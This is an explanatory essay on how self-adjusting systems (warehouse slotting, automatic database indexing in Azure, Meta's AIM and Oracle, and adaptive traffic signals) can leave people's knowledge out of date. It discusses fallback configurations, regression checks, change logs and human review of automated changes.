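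A ransomware attack in April 2021 left three warehouses of Bakker Logistiek, a Dutch company that supplied cheese to the Albert Heijn supermarkets, without software for a week. According to Loginext's *Hack at Bakker Logistics solved, AH shelves stocked again*, the company had expected to solve much of the problem manually, but this proved too optimistic. Its director, Toon Verhoeven, said that "we no longer knew where products were" and that nobody goes looking for a pallet in a warehouse that large.

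This is the clearest case of a company missing its location table. But Supply Chain Movement reported in *Hack at logistics service provider causes cheese shortage* that Bakker also could not receive orders or plan its transport, and that about 250 drivers could not set out. Even with a perfect map of the warehouse, staff would not have known what to send or on which lorry.

Askul, a Japanese supplier of office and household goods, went without its logistics system for far longer. The ransomware that struck it on 19 October 2025 also encrypted the backups, which were in the same data centre, according to Trend Micro's analysis of the company's report, *アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025). Askul accepted faxed orders for a limited range of products. It began trial shipments ten days after the attack with 37 products, including copy paper and toilet paper, and planned to expand to 237 in mid-November,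 Jiji Press reported in *Askul to Resume Online Sales in Dec. at Earliest* (2025). Shipping through the logistics system resumed after two months at two centres, with eight more to follow, according to Jiji Press' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025).

With 37 products, staff need to know only a few dozen places. A range this small could serve as a *fallback configuration*, a simple, known arrangement that a system can return to when the optimizer fails or is switched off. Askul seems to have improvised one after the attack. A warehouse could instead choose its essential products in advance and give them fixed places that the software is not allowed to change.

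Other well-known outages reveal little about finding stock by hand. A cyberattack on the brewer Asahi in 2025 stopped its order processing and deliveries, so customers would have gone without even if every crate had been in its usual place (ThaiCERT, *Asahi, Major Japanese Brewer, Halts Orders and Deliveries Following Cyberattack*). In October 2026, Albert Heijn's parent company, Ahold Delhaize, shut down its entire digital infrastructure as a precaution (The Brussels Times, *'A louse in a house'*, 2026). Albert Heijn's supermarkets were fully stocked again within a week, but its web shop still could not take orders (IntelFusions, *A week on, Albert Heijn still can't take online orders*, 2026). After an attack on the warehouse operator CEVA in July 2026, the online retailer Bol stopped selling the products stored at one affected site (TechRadar, *The CEVA Logistics data breach is having major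 knock-on effects across Europe*).

None of these outages isolates the effect of dynamic slotting. A warehouse that workers stocked at random and never rearranged would depend just as much on its location table. Rearranging the items makes copies of the table go out of date faster.

### Is it safer if nobody has to remember?

On an ordinary day, random stowing is the more robust system because nobody needs to remember where anything is. New pickers can follow the screen from their first shift, and the company doesn't lose its knowledge of where things are when an experienced picker resigns. Outdated knowledge also can't mislead anyone the way the old diagram misled the operator in the booking example.

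The reply holds only if the record is correct and staff can still read it when the main system fails, and neither is guaranteed. Batt and Gallino had to drop two weeks of data because of an error in the retailer's inventory tracking system, and Askul lost some of its backups along with the originals.

A copy of the table kept offline or on paper makes the assumption much safer. If the software moves 2% of items a day, as in the model with 1,000 settings, a copy from the night before is right about 98% of items and a week-old copy about 87%. Staff could fill most orders from either copy and leave the missing items for a count, so dynamic slotting barely weakens this fallback as long as somebody regularly renews the copy.

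Trend Micro recommends keeping a backup disconnected from the network and having a clear, proven procedure for restoring from it. A warehouse could test its procedure by filling a morning's orders from the printed list once or twice a year. This would be harder where robots carry the racks, because staff would also need a safe way to reach the racks on foot.

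## Databases that create and drop their own indexes

Suppose the booking service keeps ten million bookings in a table, in the order customers made them. To find one customer's bookings, the database can read the whole table, or it can use an *index*, a sorted list of the values in one or more columns with the location of each row. With an index on customers' names, it can find a name in about 24 comparisons by repeatedly halving the list.

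Indexes take up space and slow down changes to the table, because the database has to add each new booking to every index. *Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data-changing statement that used 76 seconds of processor time. After the automatic indexing software added indexes without accounting for this slowdown, the same statement used 155 seconds.

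A *query* is a request for data, and a *query plan* is the steps the database follows to answer it, such as which index to use and which table to read first. A component called the planner chooses the plan it estimates will use the fewest resources. Engineers usually call this component the query optimizer, but it doesn't rearrange the database. A new index can therefore change the plans of many queries, including some that nobody meant to change.

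Choosing indexes is hard because there are so many possibilities. A table with ten columns allows 820 different indexes of up to three columns, since the order of the columns matters, and there are about three trillion ways to pick five of them. Nobody can build and time them all, so tuning software usually has the query planner estimate how much work a query would take if a certain index existed. That estimate depends on predictions of how many rows each step will produce, which can be badly wrong. Chakkappen and colleagues observe that even skilled administrators rarely revise their choice of indexes when the data or the application changes, because the work takes so long.

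### Create, watch and revert

Microsoft's Azure SQL Database, a cloud service, can do this work without an administrator. According to Microsoft's *Automatic tuning overview*, it goes through these steps:

1. The service monitors queries and looks for indexes that might speed them up. It rules out any index that it expects to push the database's total use of space above 90% of the maximum.
2. It waits for a quiet period and creates the index.
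3. It measures the effect for between 30 minutes and 72 hours, taking longer when the affected queries run less often.
4. It removes the index immediately if it detects a regression, and also removes it if performance has not improved significantly.

The service can also drop duplicate indexes and indexes that no query has used for 90 days. Creating and dropping are separate options, and both are off by default. In SQL database in Fabric, a newer Microsoft product, index creation is on by default.

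Another option corrects query plans instead of changing indexes. When a query slows down after its plan changes, the service makes the database return to the last good plan. The service distinguishes a real slowdown from ordinary variation with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages while allowing for how much the measurements vary. Microsoft says the service repeats the test as more measurements arrive.

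Das, Grbic and colleagues reported in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (2019) that automatic indexing had significantly improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. But Wu, Dutt and colleagues, citing that paper in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (2025), wrote that the service had to revert about 11% of the indexes it created because they made queries slower. Those indexes had looked like improvements beforehand, and the figure excludes any slowdowns the service didn't detect.

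Reverting works unusually well for indexes. An index contains only data that is also in the table, so dropping it fully restores the earlier arrangement. The service already has the permission and records it needs to do this. Users lose no data, though they don't get back the time they spent waiting for slow queries.

Automatic index management is weakest for work that happens rarely. A report that runs once a month has only about a one in ten chance of falling within any given 72 hours. Dropping unused indexes carries a similar risk. In an exchange published by SQLServerCentral, an administrator worried that "there could be just one important one used rarely". The reply was that the service waits about three months before dropping an index. That wait protects an index used for quarterly accounts much better than one used only at the end of the year. On its more expensive tiers, Azure never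 drops indexes just because they are unused.

### Testing on a copy first

Meta's Automatic Index Manager (AIM) checks for regressions both before and after it changes a production database. It gathers measurements from every copy of a database, picks out queries that use a lot of resources, and works out from their structure which indexes might help. It then ranks the candidates by how much they save relative to the space they take up.

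Before an index reaches production, a test system replays real traffic on a temporary clone of the database, which reveals regressions that the planner's estimates miss. AIM also attaches an explanation based on measurements to each recommendation, so that people can check the reason for the change. This puts the reason into the change log, and it is often the hardest part to reconstruct later.

After the change, a separate program tracks how much processor time each type of query uses. If an automatic index slows a query, the program flags the index for removal. Meta's engineers call this protection indispensable because infrequent work, such as a monthly report, may be missing from the replayed traffic.

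To compare AIM with human administrators, the engineers copied seven production workloads, removed all the indexes except those on the tables' primary keys, and let AIM create its own. AIM's indexes performed as well as the administrators', and in five of the seven cases there were fewer of them. The table shows the number of indexes and their overlap, which is the number in both sets divided by the number in either. The last column is approximate and calculated from the others.

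| Product | Administrators' indexes | AIM's indexes | Overlap | Administrators' indexes that AIM did not recreate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 248 | 217 | 0.72 | 53 |
| B | 287 | 291 | 0.81 | 28 |
| C | 51 | 49 | 0.89 | 4 |
| D | 56 | 52 | 0.61 | 15 |
| E | 109 | 82 | 0.68 | 32 |
| F | 33 | 34 | 0.97 | 0 |
| G | 232 | 220 | 0.76 | 37 |

The overlap also roughly measures how much of the administrators' knowledge would still have applied. If Meta had put AIM's choices into production, about 169 of the administrators' 1,016 indexes, or one in six, would have disappeared, and about 98 unfamiliar ones would have replaced them. The applications would have run about as fast as before.

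Normally, AIM starts from the existing indexes and changes far less. Running it periodically saved about 2% of the processor capacity that Meta needed for this kind of database work, and roughly 31% of the queries it improved then used at most a tenth of the computing resources they had used before. Most of the resource-intensive queries came from new code whose developers had forgotten to create a supporting index. A paper about AIM appeared online in May 2026, but it cites nothing later than 2023, so these results are probably at least three years old.

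### The no-regression rule

An index can reduce a database's total work while making one query much slower. AIM therefore checks individual queries as well as the total. At least one query must improve by a required amount, and none may get worse by more than a set tolerance.

Suppose the required gain is 20% and the tolerance is 5%. If c is a query's old cost and c′ its new cost, then a set of new indexes passes if

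- c′ ≤ 0.80c for at least one query, and
- c′ ≤ 1.05c for every query.

Take three queries that cost 100, 50 and 10, and two sets of indexes that would change those costs:

| | Cost now | With set 1 | With set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer search | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Daily schedule | 50 | 52 | 58 |
| Price lookup | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 160 | 102 | 98 |

Both sets improve the customer search by far more than 20%. Set 1 adds 4% to the work of running the daily schedule, which is within the tolerance, so it passes. Set 2 adds 16% and fails, although its total work is lower.

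The rule reduces the total saving by 4 units to protect whoever waits for the daily schedule, who gains nothing from a faster customer search. Like the compatibility penalty that Bansal and colleagues proposed for AI models, it limits how much an improvement can disrupt what people already rely on. Their penalty counts new mistakes more heavily than old ones. AIM's limit is stricter because savings elsewhere can't override it.

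Slowdowns within the tolerance can still add up. If the software compares each change only with the state just before it, ten changes that each make a query 5% slower will together make it 63% slower (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63) without any of them breaking the rule. Also comparing each query with a fixed baseline, such as its speed a year ago, would catch this. The rule covers only tested queries, so AIM needs a regression detector despite its guarantee.

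### Keeping a year of work in view

Oracle's automatic indexing works in the production database. Chakkappen and colleagues explain that a clone of a large database is expensive to store and keep up to date, and that replaying all its traffic is difficult. People therefore tend to test only some queries, and may leave out the data changes that an index slows down.

Oracle's software looks for candidate indexes about every 15 minutes. It first records only a description of each one and checks whether the planner would use it. If so, the software builds the index but hides it from users' queries. It then reruns some past queries in the background with the hidden index, stopping any that take much longer than before. If a query improves enough to outweigh the work of maintaining the index, the software makes the index visible to all users' queries.

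Oracle allows for work that happens rarely by keeping a record of queries for 373 days, about a week more than a year. An index that only the year-end financial report needs will therefore still count as used. This is a simple answer to the administrator's worry about Azure, but it keeps some useless indexes for longer.

Azure removes an index that slows some queries down, even if it speeds up others. Oracle can instead keep the index and pin the slowed query to its old plan. This preserves more of the improvement but makes the database harder to predict. An administrator who doesn't know about the pinned plan may see a suitable index and wonder why the query doesn't use it.

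Administrators did not necessarily understand their indexes well even before software took over. Chakkappen and colleagues tested a typical workload from NetSuite, a suite of business software that had about 3,600 hand-made indexes. The workload did not use 81% of them, and these took up 60% of the index space. Some of the unused indexes served other customers with different data, while others had been made for queries that were no longer used. Making just 59 automatic indexes visible improved performance by 15%. Besides making people's knowledge stale, the optimizer in this case identified what was already stale.

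### Predicting regressions before they happen

Validation finds a bad index after it is built, and in Azure's case after users' queries have run on it. Wu and colleagues at Microsoft looked for a way to detect regressions from the query plans alone. They compared 1.2 million pairs of plans from four benchmarks and ten real workloads, counting a query as regressed if it took at least 50% longer with the new indexes.

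When the tuning software added all its recommended indexes at once, 46 of 724 queries (6%) regressed, and total running time fell by 47%. When it added one index at a time, 10% of the steps were regressions, and total time rose by 36%. A single customer's database caused that rise, and without it the total would have fallen by about a quarter. A few regressions could therefore outweigh many improvements.

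Most of the significant regressions came from *nested-loop joins*, in which the database takes each row from one table and looks up the matching rows in another. This is fast for a few rows and very slow for millions. A new index makes each lookup faster, so the planner is more likely to choose this method, and if it has underestimated the number of rows, the query slows down badly. This happened in 23 of the 28 regressions that Wu and colleagues traced to a known pattern. In the other five, the new plan left out some other useful step. In one, the database stopped condensing the data early because the planner estimated that a later stage would have about 20,000 rows. It had more than 500 million, and the query went from half a second to 49 seconds.

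Their detector looks for a new, expensive nested-loop join and corrects its estimated cost using row counts from the old plan, which has already run. Suppose the old plan costs 40 and the new one appears to cost 12, made up of 10 for reading the first table and 2 for the lookups. The planner expected 1,000 rows from the first table, but the old plan found 50,000 there, so there will be 50 times as many lookups. Leaving out some smaller terms, the corrected cost is

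10 + 50 × 2 = 110.

This is more than 40, so the detector rejects the index.

It did significantly better than detectors based on machine learning. Wu and colleagues trained three of those detectors on some workloads and tested them on a workload left out of the training. In almost every test, two of the three detected no regressions. They still scored well on accuracy, because a detector that never predicts a regression is right about every query that doesn't regress.

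In the menu experiments, making a program's guesses predictable did not improve speed. Here, the method that people can follow also worked better. An administrator can understand "this index will cause fifty times as many lookups as planned" and check it. However, the list of patterns is incomplete, and the detector would miss an index whose only harm is slower data loading.

### The case for not needing to know

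The relational model, which most business databases use, is meant to let people ignore all of this. Edgar Codd, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed it in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* (1970) so that users would not have to know how a machine organizes its data. He specifically asked whether programs could keep working unchanged as indexes were added and removed. A program can query a relational database for "all bookings by this customer" without mentioning an index, and the planner chooses how to find them. This separation is now called *physical data independence*.

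The strongest objection to worrying about automatic indexing is that most database users have no knowledge of indexes to lose. A menu user or a warehouse picker works directly with the arrangement that the optimizer changes, but the booking clerk never sees an index and gets the same bookings whichever ones the software created or dropped last night. Most programmers are in nearly the same position. Meta's comparison supports the objection, since replacing one in six of the administrators' indexes would have made little difference to anyone using the applications.

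Data independence guarantees that a query will return the same answer when indexes change, but not that it will return it as quickly. A query that takes 49 seconds instead of half a second may be useless to a customer on the phone. However, this is mainly a reason to test changes, because nobody needs to understand what happened if the software detects the slowdown and removes the index.

Some programs also break the separation by telling the database to use a particular index. If that index disappears, the query may fail, so Microsoft's service can stop dropping indexes automatically when queries contain such instructions.

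### When somebody does need to know

Practitioners' reports are anecdotes, so they can't establish how often things go wrong. In nearly all of them, the person affected is someone maintaining the database with a document or tool that is out of date.

*Oops, I Lost My Indexes in Azure SQL DB*, by the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited, describes a client that had used automatic indexing successfully for months. The client then released a new version of its application with a deployment tool that made the database match a description the company had stored. The description didn't include the indexes Azure had created, so the tool deleted them. To get them back, the consultancy recommended restoring a pre-release backup to a separate database and copying the missing indexes from there. It also advised changing the tool so that it would add things but never remove them.

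The optimizer had done nothing wrong here, but its changes were too easy to reverse by accident. The outdated description did harm because another program acted on it, whether or not anyone believed it.

A change log would help with this, but an earlier test found gaps in Azure's. In Brent Ozar Unlimited's *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?* (2019), the tester set up a standard mechanism for recording index changes and ran a demanding workload overnight. Azure recommended three sensible indexes, but the mechanism missed their creation, so people would have had to track their own changes and Azure's in separate places. Azure's control panel listed one index as "Executing" for hours before the work began. It later showed that another index had made two queries faster and one slower, but didn't identify the slower one.

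The tester still liked the service and thought it checked its changes far better than most administrators do. A company with no database specialist must often choose between automatic indexes that nobody understands and no tuning at all.

A missing detail in the log can cost a specialist hours. In July 2025, Azure created an index on a reporting database and reverted it about ten hours later, because the affected queries had become 108% more expensive. The consultancy Virtual-DBA tried to find out which queries these were, but the log didn't identify them. Its staff assumed that the index had slowed down a report, and planned to recreate it in compressed form. By searching the query history for that table and period, they eventually found a command that had loaded data 712 times. The index had made each load slower, and compressing it would probably have made matters worse. (The consultancy's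 account names a version of the service in which, according to Microsoft, automatic index creation isn't available, so at least one detail is doubtful.)

The automatic revert had already protected the database. The consultants' incomplete understanding became dangerous only when they were about to override the revert. This is a small example of Bainbridge's problem, in which people have to judge a machine's decision without the information it was based on. Azure keeps its tuning history for only 21 days by default, so anyone investigating a problem a month later would have even less information unless the company had arranged to store the history for longer.

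Sometimes people can't explain why the software does nothing. In *Automatic tuning is not creating indexes on our SQL database*, Hannan (2025) asked in June why the feature had stopped creating indexes. A moderator consulted an internal team and replied 13 days later that every candidate index had scored below a threshold of 33. Hannan could have seen from the settings that the feature was on, but not that every candidate had scored too low in importance for it to act.

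An index that speeds up a query can also hide a mistake in it. A reader of the 2019 test described a query that joins two tables on only one of the two columns it should use, and so returns too many rows. An administrator would normally notice the query because it is slow. Automatic indexing may make it fast enough to drop off the list of slow queries, though its results are still wrong. If anything, data independence makes this worse, because the query returns the same wrong rows with or without the index. The example is hypothetical, but it fits the finding that people notice less of a menu when its predictions are nearly always right.

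These cases narrow the objection but don't refute it. Users don't need to know about indexes, and administrators don't need to remember them because a database can list its current indexes in seconds. But the list doesn't show why an index exists, which queries depend on it, or which indexes came before it. For that, administrators need a good change log that their other tools can read.

### Letting administrators vote

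*Semi-Automatic Index Tuning* (Schnaitter and Polyzotis, 2012) describes a compromise between automatic and manual tuning. The software monitors queries and recommends indexes, and an administrator can vote for or against any index at any time. Creating or dropping an index by hand also counts as a vote. The software's next recommendation has to follow the votes, but later recommendations can override them if new queries provide enough evidence that the votes were mistaken.

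This design assumes that administrators know things the software doesn't. An administrator may know that auditors will come next month and run queries that don't appear in recent traffic. If she votes to keep the indexes those queries need, neither a 72-hour test nor a three-month limit matters. Voting could also keep her in practice, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. But it takes time, and an administrator who has stopped following the database will have little basis for a vote. Schnaitter and Polyzotis set out to produce better indexes, and their design leaves open whether voting keeps administrators' knowledge up to date.

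Votes, cloned databases and the no-regression rule work regardless of where a proposed index comes from, so they would also work for one suggested by a language model. An AI agent also allowed to rewrite queries or alter tables would need other safeguards, because dropping an index does not undo those changes.

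## Traffic signals that retime themselves

Drivers and pedestrians see how traffic signals are timed, so software that retimes the signals can leave both them and the engineers who maintain the signals with outdated expectations.

### Cycle, split and offset

Three numbers define a timing plan, according to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA):

- The *cycle length* is the time a signal takes to give every direction its turn and start again.
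- The *split* is how the cycle is divided between directions. One example in NACTO's *Signal Cycle Lengths*, guidance from the National Association of City Transportation Officials, is a 60-second cycle with 36 seconds for the major street and 24 for the minor one.
- The *offset* is the delay between the start of green at one signal and the start of green at the next. If two signals are 300 metres apart and cars travel at 10 metres a second, an offset of 30 seconds lets them reach the second signal as it turns green.

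Engineers traditionally work out a few timing plans from past traffic counts, and the signals switch between them by time of day. Anyone who knows the schedule can say what a signal should be doing at 8:15 on a Tuesday. The schedule suits the street less well over time because the traffic changes and the schedule doesn't. Retiming a signal by hand costs an estimated $2,500–3,500, according to Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018), in *Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report*.

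Engineers first tried to automate this by letting software choose between stored plans according to current traffic. According to a 2010 report from the US National Academies, this failed because traffic might have changed again by the time the signals had finished switching plans, and the switch itself disrupted traffic. British and Australian engineers then developed SCOOT and SCATS, which became the most widely used *adaptive* systems. They keep adjusting the cycle, split and offset in response to detectors in the road.

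Suppose the detectors show that few cars use the last seconds of the major street's 36-second green, while the queue on the minor street never clears. An adaptive system might move four seconds across, making the split 32 and 28, and measure again. If both streets are busy, it can lengthen the cycle. Changing from one direction to the other wastes a few seconds, so if each cycle loses 10 seconds, that is 17% of a 60-second cycle but only 8% of a 120-second one. It can also change the offset when cars arrive at the next signal too early or too late. (The four and ten seconds are invented.)

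A signal with a 60-second cycle completes 1,440 cycles a day. If software can adjust the timing in each one, no engineer can keep up by reading a change log. Engineers can still know how the software chooses the timings and what limits it has to respect. Some later systems, such as OPAC, continually calculate when to change the lights instead of using fixed cycles and offsets, so engineers have no current plan to look up.

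### What operators reported

For the 2010 report, researchers surveyed agencies that ran adaptive signals. Of the 42 they had identified in North America, 34 replied, as did 11 elsewhere. The National Academies' list of unpleasant surprises includes a "black box" whose operation was difficult to explain, a steep learning curve and a system more complicated than the agency had been told. The pleasant surprises included how well the signals responded to changing traffic and how much traffic data they stored. The report doesn't give the number of agencies that had each surprise.

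About 73% of users said they would install the same system again. The figure was about 90% for agencies with 50 or more adaptive intersections and 47% for those with fewer. These percentages fit 22 of 24 large deployments and 8 of 17 small ones, so the 47% figure is based on very few agencies. The report attributes the difference to large deployments having more staff, expertise and vendor attention. Satisfaction could also lead to larger deployments, since an agency that likes its system is more likely to extend it to 50 intersections.

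Agencies that would not install the same system again gave 22 reasons in total (each agency could give several). Nine concerned costs and four a lack of expertise within the agency. These overlap because, according to the report, the high operating costs are mainly for operations and engineering, not physical maintenance. Agencies will describe the need for engineers who understand the system as a cost problem if they pay for them, and as a lack of expertise if they can't afford them.

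From 1996, an FHWA programme called RT-TRACS tested new adaptive systems in Reston, Chicago, Seattle and Tucson. Radin and colleagues found that all the pilot sites abandoned their systems after federal support ended. A researcher who had taken part told them that the sites found the system "overly complex" and dismantled it. The systems also cost about $100,000 per intersection, and one of them, OPAC, worsened travel times and delays in most cases. Agencies had good reasons to remove such a system even if they understood it perfectly.

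Gahanna, Ohio, is better evidence that staffing matters. The city tested ACS Lite, a cheaper and simpler system that the FHWA developed in response to the earlier failures. ACS Lite reduced delays at all four test sites, but Gahanna stopped using it when the federal team left. The city didn't have the staff to maintain it properly and thought the benefits were too small to justify paying for more staff or training.

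Agencies in the 2010 survey that had switched their systems off gave few details, but their reasons included badly placed detectors, faulty hardware and software, and a lack of benefits. In some cases, budget cuts and staff reassignments coincided with construction work that removed detectors. These agencies lost their investment and any improvement in traffic, but they could go back to conventional signals and their streets remained usable. A warehouse without its location table, by contrast, can be left with stock it can't use.

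Radin and colleagues' survey suggests that most later systems stayed in use. Of 59 agencies with working adaptive signals, 73% regularly ran at least 80% of them in adaptive mode. Among 71 adopters, 66% were satisfied, 32% complained that the system needed too much extra detection or communications equipment, and 17% said it was too complicated for their staff. Only about one in six of the agencies invited completed the survey, and those that had given up on adaptive signals may have been less likely to respond.

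Both surveys asked about satisfaction and difficulty. Neither tested whether engineers could predict what their signals would do, or whether their knowledge was out of date.

### At the crossing

Pedestrians learn the pattern of a signal they use every day. Ostrow (2018), in *Eleven Ways Adaptive Signals Frustrate, Discourage, and Endanger People Who Walk*, argued that the adaptive system SCOOT had destroyed this pattern on Mercer Street, a busy Seattle road. The signals sometimes skipped the walk phase even after somebody had pressed the button. They could also flip from "walk" to "don't walk" and back without warning, and phase lengths varied considerably. Ostrow wrote that people who lived and worked nearby regularly crossed against the lights because nobody could trust them.

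With a 60-second cycle and a 7-second walk signal, a pedestrian waits at most 53 seconds for the next walk signal. If the traffic light skips one, the wait can reach 113 seconds, and the pedestrian has no way of knowing when it will end.

Ostrow was campaigning for pedestrians and didn't count how often these things happened, but agencies in the 2010 survey also reported skipped phases. The National Academies attributed such complaints mostly to a lack of expertise, poor technical support or hardware problems, and less to the design of adaptive systems.

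Some of Ostrow's other complaints are about priorities. Mercer Street's signals favoured cars travelling to and from the motorway, and a fixed plan can do the same. NACTO's own example of bad timing is a signal that gives 96 seconds to the major street and 24 to the minor one in every cycle. That timing is predictable, but it makes pedestrians wait too long. Adaptive signals can also favour people on foot. According to Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, SCOOT extends the green signal for pedestrians at busy crossings in London.

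NACTO recommends that adaptive signals vary their cycle length only a little, and that cities use them only in suburbs and around event venues, where traffic is highly variable. In *Signalization Principles*, NACTO prefers fixed signals for other urban streets because they are more predictable and give pedestrians consistent opportunities to cross. A cap on variation helps keep adaptive signals understandable. If every cycle had to last between 60 and 70 seconds, pedestrians would know roughly how long to wait, but the software couldn't use a longer cycle to clear heavy traffic.

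There is little direct evidence on how much this predictability matters. In the menu experiments it didn't make people faster, but a wrong guess there only meant having to look again, whereas a pedestrian who has stopped trusting a signal may step into traffic.

### A yearly switch-off

Kelowna, a city in western Canada, is installing adaptive signals at 35 intersections for about $50,000 each. The software adjusts the timing within limits that engineers set in advance. If the system fails or somebody turns it off, the intersections automatically revert to standard fixed timing. The City of Kelowna's *We just saved residents 20,000 hours* (2026) adds that the city will take the system offline once a year to compare its performance with traditional timing.

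The automatic return to fixed timing is a fallback configuration, and the yearly switch-off would test it on a day when engineers are ready for problems. The engineers would also see how the streets work without the software, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to spend part of each shift controlling the process by hand. Kelowna's only stated purpose for the switch-off is to check that the system is delivering real value. In April 2026 the city was still installing the system and the switch-off was still a plan, so there were no results yet.

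Such a test is reliable only if the fixed plan is up to date. Engineers have no daily reason to update that plan while an adaptive system is running, so after five years the signals might fall back on timings designed for the traffic of five years ago. This would make a failure more disruptive and make the adaptive system look better in the yearly comparison than it is. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, described the same problem in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*. His retiming tool cut time spent at intersections in Birmingham, Michigan, by as much as 20%, but he put little weight on the number because the town's fixed timings were out of date. Kelowna could avoid this problem by updating its fixed plan before each test.

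The city has reported that waiting times on Enterprise Way fell by 37%. It also says that red-light running fell by 38% on its two completed corridors after it turned on the adaptive signals. The second figure is evidence against the idea that changing signals always make people less likely to obey them, but it's a simple before-and-after comparison from a city promoting its own project.

### Advice that engineers can refuse

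Google's Project Green Light recommends timing changes to a city's engineers but never changes the signals itself. It uses anonymized movement data from phones to work out how a signal is currently timed and find small improvements. A typical recommendation would be to move five seconds from phase 1 to phase 3. If the engineers accept, Green Light measures the effect within a few weeks and recommends keeping or reversing the change.

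Since 2024, Boston had followed Google's recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalized intersections, and delay fell by an average of 13%, according to former Chief of Streets Jascha Franklin-Hodge in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. The city reversed the changes at about a third of those intersections because they had not helped or had made things worse. The City of Boston's earlier *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gave a similar average of 13.5% when the city had changed 114 intersections. Boston evaluated the changes with INRIX, a traffic analytics company, so it wasn't relying only on Google's measurements.

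Even if the city had changed all 225 intersections, a quarter of its 900, in one year, its engineers would have reviewed only four or five accepted changes a week, along with the ones they rejected. They can review that many properly, and they know about each change because they made it themselves. The method of changing, measuring and reverting resembles Azure's for database indexes, except that a person decides at each step.

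The reviews also caught errors. Green Light infers the order of the phases from how cars move, and it occasionally got the order wrong at complex intersections. Some apparent opportunities turned out to be caused by broken detectors or misconfigured plans, which the engineers could then fix. Other recommendations were sound for cars but conflicted with another goal. For example, Franklin-Hodge says a longer cycle near a train station might improve traffic flow but would delay pedestrians, who are the street's main users.

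The transport authority in Manchester, England, told Scientific American that its engineers frequently ignored suggestions from Google's Green Light because they had deliberately set signals to favour buses or keep commuters out of residential areas. The project's product manager said Google had chosen test intersections to avoid complications such as bus lanes and busy pedestrian crossings. A fully automatic version with the same objective would have undone the Manchester engineers' choices, and someone would have had to notice that the buses were slower and work out why.

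This arrangement limits Green Light. It can't respond to a crash or a football crowd as an adaptive system can, and it doesn't analyse whole corridors. Franklin-Hodge warns that an improvement at one intersection may move the queue to another with less room for it. But a city takes little risk by trying it. Vancouver joined in July 2026 without connecting its signals to Google or sharing its timing plans, and can leave with 60 days' notice, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

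### Rules an engineer can read

Researchers have tried to make fast, automatic signal control interpretable. Many recent controllers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which ones reduce delay. The result is normally a neural network with thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2019), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, required the controller to use a "regulatable" function. It gives each combination of green lights a score, g, based on measurements such as the number of stopped cars, and the controller picks the combination with the highest score. For every measurement s, the slope ∂g/∂s must never change sign, so if more stopped cars raise a combination's score in one situation, they can't lower it in another.

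The simplest example compares keeping westbound traffic moving with switching to eastbound traffic. In the table, each direction's total is the sum of the points for its through and left-turn lanes.

| | Queue | Approaching cars | Waiting time | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 3.64 | 2.87 | 4.65 | 11.37 | 22.53 |
| Eastbound | 6.57 | 1.67 | 11.07 | 0 | 19.31 |

Westbound traffic keeps its green light, mainly because cars are approaching at speed. An engineer may know that the eastbound left-turn lane is short and that a queue there soon blocks the road. That queue contributes 5.32 points to the eastbound total. Raising its weight by 70% would add 3.72 points, bringing the total to 23.03 and switching the signal.

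The controller that Ault and colleagues tested was harder to follow. It had 352 adjustable numbers, so an engineer could tell which way each measurement pushed the decision but could hardly calculate the decision by hand. In a simulation of a busy intersection in Murray, Utah, it reduced delay by up to 19.4% compared with ordinary signals that respond to detectors. A neural network did better. A slower method of tuning the controller's readable function made it competitive with the network but needed thousands of simulated days of traffic. Some of the gap was therefore due to the difficulty of training the function rather than its readable form.

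Later work found much shorter rules. Liao, Mei and Zhang (2025), in *SymLight*, searched for formulas that give each traffic movement a priority. One of their results for an intersection in Hangzhou, China, was

priority = L × D²

where L measures how full the incoming lane is and D measures how many cars are close enough to get through during one green light. For two equally full lanes, having twice as many cars nearby makes the priority four times as high. SymLight's rules had shorter average travel times than all the neural controllers in six simulated road networks. In the Hangzhou case the average was 90 seconds, compared with 103 for the best neural controller, and in the Los Angeles network it was 410 compared with 490.

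Making a controller readable sometimes makes it perform worse. In *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose short formulas that imitate a trained neural controller. Software rejected formulas that broke basic principles of traffic control, then selected for similarity to the neural controller and short travel times. The table shows averages over 35 simulated combinations of road network and traffic.

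| Neural controller imitated | Travel time with the readable rule | Decisions that matched |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 12% shorter | 71% |
| FRAP | 12% shorter | 63% |
| MPLight | 1% shorter | 73% |
| EcoLight, with the rule free to choose any phase | 23% shorter | 48% |
| EcoLight, original version | 18% longer | 84% |
| TinyLight | 8% longer | 64% |

The results varied widely across cases. The rules based on CoLight had a better average than the original, but did at least as well in only 17 of the 35 cases. The comparison behind the largest gain is also a little unfair, because the rule could choose any phase, while the original EcoLight could only keep the current phase or move to the next.

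The EcoLight results show why a city shouldn't run a neural controller and use a readable imitation to explain it. The rule that matched the original's decisions most often, 84% of the time, also lost the most performance, since a small share of different decisions can build up into long queues. Xie and colleagues' rules may be useful, but only as replacements for the neural controllers, because then an engineer who reads the rule knows what the signal is using.

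That knowledge stays true while the timings change every minute, as long as the rule stays the same. Ault and colleagues designed their controller to keep learning in use, so an engineer's knowledge of its weights would become outdated. All three studies used simulations, and none tested whether traffic engineers could predict a signal's behaviour better with a readable rule.

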